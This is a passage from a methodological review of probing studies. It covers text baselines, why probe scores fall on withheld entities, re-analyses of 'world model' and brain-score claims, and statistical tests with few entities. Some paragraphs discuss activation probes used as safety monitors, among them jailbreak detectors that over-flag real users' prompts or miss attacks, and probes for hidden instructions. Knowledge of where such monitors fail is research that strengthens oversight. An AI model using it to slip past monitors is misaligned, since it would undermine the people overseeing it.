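Rupa and Andy ran four controls, but none tested a word-count classifier on the withheld texts. The wording could well matter. For example, the MIT licence grants permission while both of its paraphrases deny it, so a probe could use that contrast to separate the licence from a paraphrase, but not to separate the two paraphrases. When they matched memorised and control continuations on vocabulary, the probe's accuracy was between 59.0% and 72.7%. The main results also rest on only five to eight texts per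 model. A larger set of 30 texts from Pythia's training data gave a difference of 0.413 at the best layer, but 28 of them came from GitHub.

Other studies test on new entities without a text baseline. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma, 2026) trained probes to identify which of 23 misconceptions lay behind a wrong answer to a maths question. On topics absent from the training data, the probes were 41% to 47% accurate. The paper compares this only with chance and with always guessing the most common misconception, which is right 9.6% of the time. Some misconceptions may occur mainly on certain kinds of question, so a classifier using only word counts might score well above 9.6%.

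A text baseline takes little extra work. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a TF-IDF classifier on the same synthetic conversations as a probe that flags conversations where mistakes could have serious consequences. The probe did significantly better than the classifier on separate datasets.

### Why the score fell

A drop on new entities may have more than one cause. To test whether the probe relied on a shortcut, a researcher can break the shortcut in entities the probe was trained on. If the probe fails on matched cases from familiar datasets, the failure cannot be due to the entities being new. Showing that a classifier can recognise the entity is weaker evidence, because the probe may not use that information.

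The new entities may simply be harder. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, separate this from a failure to transfer by training a second probe on the new entities themselves. Let $SS$ be the score of a probe on the source it trained on, $ST$ its score on a new target, and $TT$ the score of a probe trained and tested on that target, always using separate test records. Then

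$$\text{source drop} = SS - ST, \qquad \text{target drop} = TT - ST.$$

If a probe scores 0.90 on the source it was trained on and 0.70 on the target, the source drop is 0.20. If a probe trained on the target scores only 0.72 there, the target drop is 0.02, and most of the fall reflects a harder target. If the target-trained probe scores 0.90, the target is no harder than the source, and the fall reflects a failure to transfer.

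Jafar and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its next answer would be wrong. Across nine medical question-answering corpora, the probes averaged an AUC of 0.624 when tested on the corpus they were trained on and 0.558 when tested on another. For five reading-comprehension corpora, the figures were 0.759 and 0.709. Same-corpus results varied widely among the medical corpora, with an AUC of 0.846 on one and 0.419 on another. The 0.419 is very uncertain because that corpus had only eight wrong answers among its 130 test questions. A probe trained on the target corpus is a useful reference only if that corpus has enough examples of both right and wrong answers.

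Labels may also mean different things in different corpora. In one of the learner corpora, the level is an average of three raters' judgements, in another it comes from pairwise comparisons by 37 judges, and in a third it reflects the course the learner attended. A probe could measure proficiency well and still disagree with some of these labels. Having the same raters grade a sample from every corpus would show how much of the drop comes from the labels.

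Sometimes the probe still ranks cases well but its threshold no longer fits. In Fomin's study, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across withheld datasets. The best threshold was 0.01 on BIPIA, a dataset of hidden instructions, but the AUC there was only 0.655, so moving the threshold could not have fixed everything. To check for a threshold problem, a researcher can compute AUC within each new entity, then choose a threshold on some of its labelled records and test it on the rest. A constant offset causes a similar problem for numerical targets. If every predicted date is exactly 50 years too late, the correlation is perfect but R² may be negative.

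*Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports two failures in detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal states. One detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless prompts in a curated dataset, but the detector wrongly flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts reduced the false alarms, but the detector then caught few of the attacks in several categories, despite a high AUC for each.

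Another possibility is that the probe trained on too few entities to learn what they have in common. Training on increasing numbers of entities while keeping the total number of records fixed would test this. If the gain on new entities is still rising at the largest number, more entities would probably help. Jafar and colleagues raised the average AUC on a new medical corpus from 0.558 to 0.627 by training on eight corpora instead of one, nearly matching the 0.637 of probes trained on the target corpus. But this also gave the probe about eight times as many records, so the improvement may not be due entirely to variety.

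How much a probe benefits from varied training data depends on the property it detects. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained monitoring probes on different kinds of synthetic conversation. Probes for instructions needed many kinds, because training on one kind did not prepare them for the others. For high-stakes conversations, training on one kind prepared the probe for nearly all the others.

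Finally, the new targets may lie outside the range in the training data. A probe trained on books from 1800 to 1950 has to extrapolate for a book from 2010. A probe for longitude has to do the same when a researcher withholds a whole continent, a case covered in the next section. Researchers can identify the problem by scoring targets inside the training range separately from those outside it. Predictions outside the range do not prove that the targets are outside it too. In the learner study, linear regression often predicted proficiency levels below the lowest or above the highest, even though every level stayed in the training data whichever corpus the researchers withheld.

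### Why a failed transfer does not prove absence

A probe that fails on new entities may have missed information that the representation contains. Many sets of weights can fit the training entities, and training may not favor the ones that transfer. Jafar and colleagues showed this by changing only how they fit the probe. After training on eight medical corpora, a probe on all 2,560 activations had an AUC of 0.627 on the ninth. Keeping only 250 activations that separated right from wrong answers consistently across the training corpora raised it to 0.689. Even 250 activations chosen at random gave 0.678 on average, so most of the improvement came from having fewer weights to fit. The best of these smaller probes also beat word-count baselines on new corpora.

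If the researchers had stopped at one training corpus and an AUC of 0.558, they might have concluded that the activations held almost no general information about errors. Before drawing that conclusion, a researcher should tune the penalty on withheld training entities, add more entities, and try other types of probe. The researcher can also train a probe on some of the new entities and test it on others of the same kind. If the retrained probe beats a retrained baseline, the representation did contain useful information that the original probe did not detect.

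## Two published claims re-examined: maps in language models and predictions of brain activity

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn only superficial statistics or something closer to a model of the world. From their probes for place and time, they concluded that Llama-2 has at least the basic ingredients of such a model. The probes did very well on names they had not been trained on. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how well simpler predictors do on the same names and on how new the test names really were.

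### The map in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted ridge regressions to the activations of each name's last token. The largest of their six datasets has 39,585 places from around the world, and another has 37,539 historical figures with their years of death. For Llama-2 70B, R² was 0.91 for the coordinates of places and 0.84 for year of death. Small neural networks did little better than linear probes, and larger language models did better than smaller ones. The weakest result was an R² of 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure.

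Their random split put different names in the training and test sets, and for songs, films and books they also kept each creator's works in the same set. But the training data still included places closely related to the test places. For example, a probe tested on Lyon had been trained on Marseille and many other French places.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw the problem this creates. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country, active whenever a name belongs to a place there. A probe can assign France's coordinates to the French direction and Kenya's to the Kenyan direction, which puts every place at the centre of its country. The map would then come from the probe's training labels, and the model would represent only which country a place is in.

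To test this, they withheld one country at a time and measured proximity error. For each entity, this is the share of entities whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was new. Withholding a century of historical figures barely changed the error, from 0.115 to 0.119. The probes tended to put a withheld country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong absolute position.

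They called this weak evidence that the model represents space, because features for larger regions could produce the same pattern. Plain word associations might produce it too, since withholding Belgium leaves France and the Netherlands in the training data, and texts about the three countries share a lot of vocabulary.

### What word vectors can predict

Barenholtz, in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the missing baseline. He replaced Llama-2's activations with the average static embedding of the words in each name, and kept the same entities, split and type of probe. With three standard sets of embeddings, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

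The vocabulary partly explains this. The vectors for eastern place names are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", those for western names are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", and those for southern names are closer to "dengue". Closeness to some single words correlates with a coordinate at up to 0.45, although none of these words gives a location.

Averaged word vectors don't distinguish between places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has one static vector for each Wikipedia article. Each vector is trained to predict the words around links to its article and the other articles it is linked with. The table covers the 5,984 places and 4,707 figures in the test set that have such a vector.

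| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
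| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

By R², the entity vectors match Pythia on coordinates and Llama-2 on year of death. But Pythia's median error in kilometres is less than half that of the entity vectors. R² depends on squared errors, so a few enormous misses can outweigh many small errors. For example, nine errors of 5 degrees and one of 150 have nearly the same sum of squares as ten errors of 48 degrees, but the median errors are 5 and 48 degrees. Saying that entity vectors match Pythia on places is therefore misleading without naming the metric.

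The entity vectors also have advantages that a language model lacks. Barenholtz supplies the identity of each entity, which Llama-2 has to infer from the name, and the vectors come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. The links may help too, because articles about small towns usually link to their region and country, so the training data include geographical information that editors added by hand. Barenholtz presents the entity vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations can support most of the probe's accuracy, and doesn't claim that the comparison is even. That is reasonable, though "associations" here covers more than which words occur together.

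Llama-2's gain over averaged word vectors is large and holds up under the obvious checks. Cutting its activations from 4,096 dimensions to 300, the size of the word vectors, lowered R² by at most 0.02. Averaging the model's own input embeddings over each name gave an R² of only 0.53 and 0.60 for the two coordinates, so most of the gain comes from the model's layers. Barenholtz also joined GloVe vectors to the activations, which raised R² by at most 0.01 over the activations alone. The joint R² exceeded that of GloVe alone by 0.41 for latitude, 0.35 for longitude and 0.28 for year of death. These conditional gains show clearly that Llama-2 adds something to averaged word vectors, but what kind of thing it adds is disputed.

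### Sorting by country and century

Barenholtz argues that most of the advantage comes from sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. The main evidence is an oracle, a predictor that receives the true country of each test place and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places. Although it has no information about where a place is within its country, its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A similar oracle for centuries has an R² of 1.00.

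The figure for centuries sounds too good, but simple arithmetic explains it. The standard deviation of the years of death is roughly 450 years. Within a century it is about 29 years if deaths are evenly spread, so knowing only the century gives

$$R^2 \approx 1 - \frac{29^2}{450^2} \approx 0.996.$$

An R² of 0.9 on these datasets is thus not evidence of a detailed map or timeline. Llama-2 does not even sort places into countries perfectly. When Barenholtz replaced each of its predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

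To measure the finer ordering, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated what was left. For latitude, the correlation was 0.35 for Llama-2, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe. For longitude, it was 0.23, 0.12 and 0.05. Within centuries, no representation in this comparison exceeded 0.12. Llama-2 clearly does best on places, but none of these probes predicts locations within a country well.

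A further experiment suggests that the activations hold more detail than this. Barenholtz removed everything in them that a linear model could predict from the country label and trained a new probe on the remainder. The within-country correlations for Llama-2 rose to 0.55 and 0.53, probably because the original probe was trained to reduce the total error, most of which comes from confusing countries. With country information removed, the new probe only had to fit position within a country. When Barenholtz also removed what GloVe could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39.

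So averaged word vectors account for a minority of Llama-2's within-country ordering, which favours the model, though the paper's emphasis on coarse sorting tends to obscure this. Entity vectors might account for more. Large countries also strongly influence these correlations, because their places can lie far from the country's average, and some of the ordering may itself be sorting by state or province. For historical figures, the same procedure left a correlation within centuries of 0.13 after removing the century and only 0.03 after also removing the GloVe part.

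### Withheld continents and periods

Linear probes trained on four continents failed to locate places on the fifth. If Llama-2 had a map that a linear probe could read directly, its probe should have succeeded. With each continent withheld in turn, R² was negative for every representation, ranging from −0.03 to −0.94, and Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. A negative R² means that the predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average coordinates of the withheld places, although no probe had access to that average.

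This test is harsh for reasons that have little to do with language models. Without the Americas, the training data contain almost no longitudes far west of Europe, and the probes missed American longitudes by a median of 142 to 153 degrees with every representation. For Oceania, Pythia's median error was 181 degrees, even though no two longitudes on a globe are more than 180 degrees apart. The regression treats longitude as a straight line and doesn't account for the fact that its two ends meet in the Pacific.

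Africa gives a fairer test of longitude because it lies between the Americas and Asia. Llama-2's median error there was 17 degrees, compared with 33 for GloVe and 28 for Word2Vec. Llama-2's map is still poor, since 17 degrees is about a quarter of the continent's width, but it is substantially better than the maps from word vectors.

The language models' advantage is clearer when whole periods are withheld. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five equal blocks by year of death and withheld each block in turn. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the entity vectors. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years for Llama-2 and 183 years for GloVe. Llama-2's error was about the same on random splits, where it averaged 101 years.

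The entity vectors nearly matched Llama-2 at predicting year of death under a random split, but they failed on new periods. This suggests that the two representations reach similar scores in different ways, although the entity vectors cover only 63% of the historical figures. Random splits alone would not have shown this difference.

Barenholtz's largest transformer has 7 billion parameters, while Gurnee and Tegmark's strongest results came from one with 70 billion, which may generalise better. Results from word vectors also can't show whether a model uses the information a probe decodes from it. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2 7B whose activation tracked the release dates of artworks. Fixing it at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. Three examples give only limited support for a general claim, but they are evidence that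 the model uses the information, which no decoding baseline could provide. To distinguish a map from associations, Barenholtz suggests testing entities whose location or date differs from what their names imply. An example would be a town in Louisiana with a French name.

### Pain, emotion and commercial embeddings

The same baseline applies to claims about internal states. Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) found a direction in 25 language models that separates sentences describing pain from matched controls, with AUCs of 0.91 to 1.00 on their main set. Barenholtz got AUCs of 0.85 to 0.88 from averaged word vectors. The word vectors did much worse (0.66 to 0.71) at separating pain from intense positive experiences, which all the language models could do.

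For emotions, Barenholtz used stories that another language model had written under instructions never to name the emotion. Averaged word vectors still separated each of twelve emotions from the rest with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, evidently because a story about grief contains related vocabulary even when the word "grief" is banned. The stories from the original study of Claude had not been released, so this result tests that study's method but does not allow a direct comparison with Claude.

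Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, cite the original work as showing that language models form models of space and time, and look for the same signals in embeddings from OpenAI, Google and others. They subtract the embeddings of late texts from those of early ones to get a time axis, then rank other texts along it. As a control, they build the axis from randomly chosen texts, which should give correlations near zero if the signal is real. This control can rule out noise but not differences in vocabulary. Presidential speeches from 1988 and 2019 discuss different wars and technologies, so an axis built from averaged word vectors might also order them by date.

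### Predicting the brain from GPT-2

The second claim is about predicting brain activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen across thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers give the same text to a person in a scanner and to a language model, then train a regression to predict each voxel's activity from the model's activations. The model's brain score is the accuracy of these predictions on new text.

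In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three datasets. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, had the best brain scores, and on one dataset it accounted for all the variance not due to noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to have higher brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how the human brain understands language. They also suggested that the transformer design itself might make computations more brain-like, because even untrained models scored surprisingly well.

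Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined all three datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* They focused on one in which people read short passages a sentence at a time, with one scan after each sentence. That dataset has two experiments, one with 384 sentences and the other with 243.

### A feature that encodes only closeness in time

Earlier studies had used shuffled splits, which assign individual sentences to the training and test sets at random, so three sentences of a passage might be in the training set and the fourth in the test set. Brain recordings are autocorrelated. Measurements close together in time resemble each other, partly because of the text and partly because of unrelated processes. The passage therefore acts as an entity, and a regression can succeed by identifying which passage a sentence comes from.

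To find out how far this alone could go, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features without any language in it. Each sentence gets as many features as there are sentences in the experiment. Ignoring some detail at the ends of passages, feature $j$ of sentence $i$ is

$$x_{ij} \propto \begin{cases} e^{-(i-j)^2/2\sigma^2} & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same passage,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

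Neighbouring sentences in a passage get similar features, while sentences from different passages share none. When three sentences of a passage are in the training set, the regression fits the typical activity during that passage and predicts something similar for the fourth. When the whole passage is new, its features were all zero in training, so the regression can only predict the average.

On shuffled splits, these features beat GPT2-XL in both experiments. They accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the larger experiment and 62.7% in the smaller one. In the dataset where people listened to stories and were scanned every two seconds, the features' R² was more than 100 times that of GPT2-XL.

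This doesn't prove that GPT2-XL's score on shuffled splits came from timing alone. Sentences in one passage also share a topic, so features that identify the passage will capture some of the brain's response to its content. With shuffled splits, we can't separate the effect of timing from the response to content, which is reason enough to stop using them.

Contiguous splits keep each passage entirely in the training set or the test set. Shuffling reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, whereas a uniform increase in scores would have left comparisons between layers and models intact. The early and late layers predicted best on shuffled splits, and the middle layers predicted best on contiguous ones. The correlations between the two sets of layer scores were −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments. A researcher who used shuffled splits to find the most brain-like layer would have picked one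 of the worst layers as measured on contiguous splits.

### Why an untrained network seemed brain-like

Feghhi and colleagues then asked what the untrained GPT2-XL was contributing on contiguous splits. They suspected it was encoding two simple features, the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in the passage. A network with random weights can encode both. One of its operations turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so summing a sentence's token vectors gives a larger total for a longer sentence. The network also adds a fixed vector for each position in the text, and even random position vectors give sentences at the same point in different passages similar representations.

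Length and position alone predicted brain activity better than any combination that included the untrained network. At the 5% significance level, adding the network improved predictions for 1.8% of voxels in one experiment and 1.3% in the other, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. After correction for the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of findings that are false, no voxel showed a significant improvement. Errors on neighbouring sentences were correlated, which makes false positives more likely in this test, so the lack of any improvement after correction is fairly convincing. On these data, the untrained network provides no evidence that the transformer design is brain-like.

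### What training adds

The trained GPT2-XL does better. Feghhi and colleagues added feature sets in order of complexity, with a separate penalty for each, and recorded R² on contiguous splits. Each row after the first gives the best combination that includes the newest feature set, though that combination may leave out earlier sets.

| Features | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 0.0315 | 0.0371 |
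| Sentence length and position | 0.0134 | 0.0314 |
| Adding static word embeddings | 0.0248 | 0.0395 |
| Adding vectors for word senses | 0.0260 | 0.0398 |
| Adding sentence structure | 0.0268 | 0.0425 |
| Adding GPT2-XL | 0.0319 | 0.0449 |

Length, position and static word embeddings reached about three quarters of GPT2-XL's score in one experiment and exceeded it in the other. When the researchers chose the best combination for each voxel, these three features accounted for 81% and 90% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the two experiments. GloVe gave similar results to the word embeddings in the table, which were made by averaging another transformer's activations and so might seem to make the comparison unfair.

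The last two rows need a more careful reading because Feghhi and colleagues represented sentence structure by averaging GPT2-XL's own activations over 100 sentences with the same grammar and different words. If these features predict brain activity, that is partly due to GPT2-XL, so the row for static embeddings is a better baseline for measuring the gain over simple statistics. From that row to the full combination, R² rises by 0.0071 and 0.0054. These gains are small in absolute terms, but not relative to GPT2-XL's total score, which is under 0.04.

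A larger study by the same group, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), tested 45 models on contiguous splits and confirmed most of this. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores was significant only when the comparison included static word embeddings, which do badly at both, and it disappeared among models that process context. The 2021 study's finding that every contextual model outscored the static embeddings did hold up.

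Hadidi and colleagues also found that GPT2-XL predicted brain activity significantly better than position, word rate and GloVe combined when they compared scores across the ten people who had read passages, for two of the three ways of extracting its activations. But it significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4% of individual voxels. In the story dataset, it did not improve on position and word rate in any of the 60 brain regions. However, a position feature may capture some of the brain's response to language, because in a third dataset, of isolated sentences, brain activity rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning.

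The method of extracting activations produced a separate artefact. Models such as GPT-2 use only the text before each token, while models such as BERT use the whole sentence. On the passage data, GPT-style models were significantly better than BERT-style models in 51.1% of comparisons using the last token's activations, but in less than 10% using the average or sum over all tokens.

### Replies and evidence from other datasets

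Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, reviewed a preprint of the larger study and agreed that shuffled splits had undermined important results. Nastase's main worry was that readers would dismiss the whole field. Many groups had long used contiguous splits or entirely new stories, and some had included word rate as a control since 2016. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores had also been found in much larger datasets, including one with fMRI from 100 people. Nastase suggested that the three datasets were unusual, with few participants and simple or isolated sentences.

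The published version addresses much of this criticism. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three datasets and report that only one of 28 studies on other datasets used shuffled splits. Nastase had also objected that the preprint scaled its features on the whole dataset before splitting it, a leak of the kind described earlier. The published version scales them within the training folds.

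*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) defends the alignment using the 243-sentence experiment. Models trained on protein sequences had brain scores of at most 0.03, compared with 0.23 for the weakest model trained on text. This is good evidence that training on language matters, but it doesn't show that context matters, because static word embeddings are learned from language too. Removing the models' position information also lowered their scores, by up to 0.4. Parra interprets this as a sign that sentence structure matters, but scores would also fall if position itself predicts brain activity.

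Parra's finding that GPT-style models beat BERT-style ones has another explanation. The BERT-style vectors came from a single special token, while the GPT-style vectors were averages over the sentence. Parra describes five 80/20 splits but doesn't say whether sentences from the same passage were kept on the same side of each split.

*Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (Merlin and Toneva, 2022) gives better evidence for something beyond single words. Merlin and Toneva used recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and tested on parts of the chapter not used in training. They compared GPT-2's brain scores for the original text with its scores after shuffling the words in each 20-word window. Shuffling keeps the same words and the same number of them, so static embeddings and word rate cannot explain a difference. It also makes GPT-2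 worse at predicting the next word. To cancel that effect, they fine-tuned a second copy of the model until shuffling hurt its next-word prediction by about as much, and compared the two drops in brain score.

A difference remained in two areas associated with language, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus. The cancellation works only if brain scores change linearly with next-word prediction. Merlin and Toneva cite the 2021 study for this assumption. That study is now weak support, but they also found a correlation of 0.61 in their own data, so their result is still reasonable evidence that GPT-2 captures something about combinations of words that also matters in the brain.

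Newer work has begun to adopt the corrected design. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) uses the same three datasets and keeps each group of related passages, each story and each sentence within a single fold. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that brain scores rise with model size and context length. Averaged word vectors cannot explain an effect of context length, because they do not depend on the preceding text. A signal for position in the text might explain it, since a longer context gives a model more information about its position.

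### Different errors, different remedies

Barenholtz reproduced the Llama-2 7B scores to within 0.01, so Gurnee and Tegmark's measurements stand, but high accuracy does not establish that the model contains a map. In the brain studies, the measurements themselves changed with the train-test split. GPT-style models no longer outperformed the others, and the link with next-word prediction disappeared. No choice of baseline could have made those comparisons valid while sentences from the same passage appeared in both the training and test sets.

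The remaining gains also call for different follow-up work. Llama-2's advantage over averaged word vectors was measured on thousands of test places with known coordinates, so more data of the same kind would add little. Tests on places where location and word associations conflict would be more informative. GPT2-XL's advantage was measured on noisy recordings for a few hundred sentences, while each of its layers supplies 1,600 features. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting may disadvantage it against simpler predictors. A gain of less than 0.01 in R² could therefore understate what the model captures, and only longer recordings with the same controls could show by how much.

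## Testing a gain when there are few entities

A probing study can have thousands of records but very few entities. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, for example, had 6,049 essays but only nine corpora. With more essays from the same corpora, they could measure the gain on each corpus more precisely, but they would learn little about how much the gain varies between corpora. A prediction about a tenth corpus depends on that variation.

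Suppose a study has eight entities with 500 records each. Leave-one-entity-out evaluation gives eight gains in accuracy: 0.06, 0.04, 0.05, −0.01, 0.03, 0.02, 0.07 and −0.02, with a mean of 0.03.

A record-level test treats all 4,000 records as independent. If either the probe or the baseline, but not both, is right on 9% of records, the standard error of the mean gain is 0.0047. The mean is then more than six standard errors above zero, with a p-value below one in a billion. But the eight gains have a standard deviation of 0.032, so the standard error calculated from them is 0.032/√8, or 0.011, and the mean is only 2.6 standard errors above zero.

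The record-level test goes wrong because it leaves out the first term of

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{km}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of entities, $m$ is the number of records in each, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true gain across entities, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the record-level differences within an entity. In the example, unlimited records from the same eight entities would lower the standard error only from 0.0113 to 0.0103, so the study has close to eight observations for a claim about new entities. Adding eight more entities would lower the standard error to about 0.0080.

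The loss can be large in real data. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) followed the accounts of 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. Some items changed so little within a company that the 89,931 records were equivalent to only 3,645 independent observations, little more than one per company. For the least persistent item, they were equivalent to 58,452.

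### An interval and a p-value from eight gains

Both procedures below start from one paired difference per entity, which is the difference between the probe's and the baseline's scores on the same records. Pairing helps because a hard entity lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of that effect.

To bootstrap whole entities, the researcher randomly draws eight entities from the original eight with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher averages their gains, repeats the draw 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. If the metric must be computed on pooled records, the researcher includes all of an entity's records each time it is drawn.

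The sign-flip test asks how often a mean this large would arise if the representation added nothing. It assumes that each entity's gain would then be as likely to have the opposite sign, so the 0.06 could equally well have been −0.06. Eight gains have 2⁸, or 256, sign patterns. Ignoring signs, the gains add up to 0.30, and the observed total is 0.24, so a pattern does at least as well only if the gains it makes negative add up to 0.03 or less. Seven patterns qualify:

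- no gain negative;
- only the 0.01, only the 0.03, or only one of the two 0.02s (four patterns);
- the 0.01 together with either 0.02 (two patterns).

The one-sided p-value is 7/256, or 0.027, and the two-sided value is 0.055. A one-sided test is reasonable only if the researcher decided, before seeing the results, to test only whether the representation helps.

The test also gives a confidence interval. The researcher subtracts a candidate value from all eight gains and reruns the test. The interval consists of the candidates that the test does not reject. The table compares this interval with those from the bootstrap and an ordinary t-test.

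| Method | 95% interval for the mean gain | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Entity bootstrap | 0.009 to 0.050 | |
| t-test on the eight gains | 0.003 to 0.057 | 0.033 |
| Sign-flip test | 0.000 to 0.057 | 0.055 |

The bootstrap interval is the narrowest because this simple version, unlike the t-test, doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only eight values. With so few entities, the interval is too narrow. The choice of test can also change whether the result is significant at the 5% level. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which flips signs in the same way but replaces each gain's size with its rank, gives a p-value of 0.047 on these data. Researchers should therefore choose the test before they see the gains.

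With eight entities, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/256, or about 0.004, however large the gains are. That may not remain significant after correcting for the many layers tried. With five entities, the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.063, so a two-sided test cannot reach the 5% level.

The symmetry assumption can fail badly. Suppose the representation gains 0.01 on 90% of entities and loses 0.09 on the other 10%, so its average gain is zero. In 43% of studies with eight entities, all eight will come from the larger group, and the sign-flip test will give a p-value of 0.004. The bootstrap will also miss the problem, because every resample averages 0.01. Since the problem can't be detected from those eight numbers, a researcher who knows of a way for the probe to fail badly on occasional entities, such as a change of language, should look for such entities before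 trusting either method.

### What the folds share

Both methods also wrongly treat the eight gains as independent. Any two of the eight probes share six of their seven training entities, and each test entity helps to train the other seven probes. An unusual entity can therefore shift several gains together.

If the gains from $K$ folds have variance $\sigma_f^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, then

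$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{K}\big[1+(K-1)\rho\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}[s^2] = \sigma_f^2(1-\rho),$$

where $s^2$ is the variance that the researcher measures between folds. A positive correlation makes the mean more variable while making the folds look more alike. With eight folds and a correlation of 1/8, the true variance of the mean is more than twice the usual estimate, $s^2/K$. The researcher cannot solve for the correlation, because one measured variance cannot determine two unknowns. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of data.

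Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, found that 97% of 210 studies in prominent journals used tests that wrongly assume independent folds. To measure the effect, they took two copies of a dataset and scrambled the same share of labels in each, so that models trained on the two copies had equal expected performance. With ten folds, the t-test and the Wilcoxon test gave false positives 19% of the time on average instead of 5%. Repeating cross-validation makes the estimate more stable but adds no new data, so when the researchers repeated it 30 times and counted every fold as a new observation, the rate rose to 77%.

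Entering individual records raised the false-positive rate further. For a single ten-fold run on one dataset, it rose from 24% to 38%. A paired permutation test, which flips signs, also produced too many false positives, so it does not avoid the dependence.

The most convenient remedy is the corrected resampled t-test, which Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003. It assumes that the correlation equals the share of the data in each test fold, which turns the formulas above into

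$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right) s^2}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean gain and $J$ is the number of fold results. For the eight entities, $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$ is 1/7. The standard error rises from 0.011 to 0.017, the two-sided p-value becomes 0.11, and the interval runs from −0.009 to 0.069.

That correlation is a guess, and nobody has shown that it suits withheld entities, which differ from one another more than random folds do. In one set of simulations by Zeng and colleagues, the corrected test gave significantly too many false positives in 44% of scenarios with ten folds, while in another set its false positive rate was acceptable. The corrected interval is best used to check how much the conclusion depends on assuming independence.

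Zeng and colleagues propose a test that estimates the correlation instead. It repeatedly splits the data into random halves and cross-validates within each half, so the two results share no data. In their main simulations, it controlled false positives and had more power than the other valid tests. But with eight entities, each half would have only four. Holding one out would leave three for training, and results from probes trained on three entities may not apply to probes trained on seven.

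The measured gain also varies when the probe is retrained on different entities. If a researcher trains one probe and resamples only the test entities, the interval describes only that probe. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* (Chen, Samuelson and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the performance of one trained model from the average performance of models trained on different samples of the same size. A developer about to deploy a fixed monitor needs to know how that one model performs. A claim that the representation adds information is about average performance, so its interval should also reflect how the gain would change with different training entities.

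Resampling the training entities and refitting both predictors each time captures some of this variation. All copies of an entity have to stay on the same side of the split. A resample of eight entities contains only 5.3 different ones on average, so the refitted probes will usually do worse than the original, and the spread of their gains is more informative than the average.

### When one model contains the other's features

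Researchers often compare two AUCs with the DeLong test, which divides the difference by its estimated standard error and treats the ratio as normally distributed. The two models used to measure a conditional gain are nested, meaning that one includes every feature of the other, and the DeLong test can be unreliable for such models.

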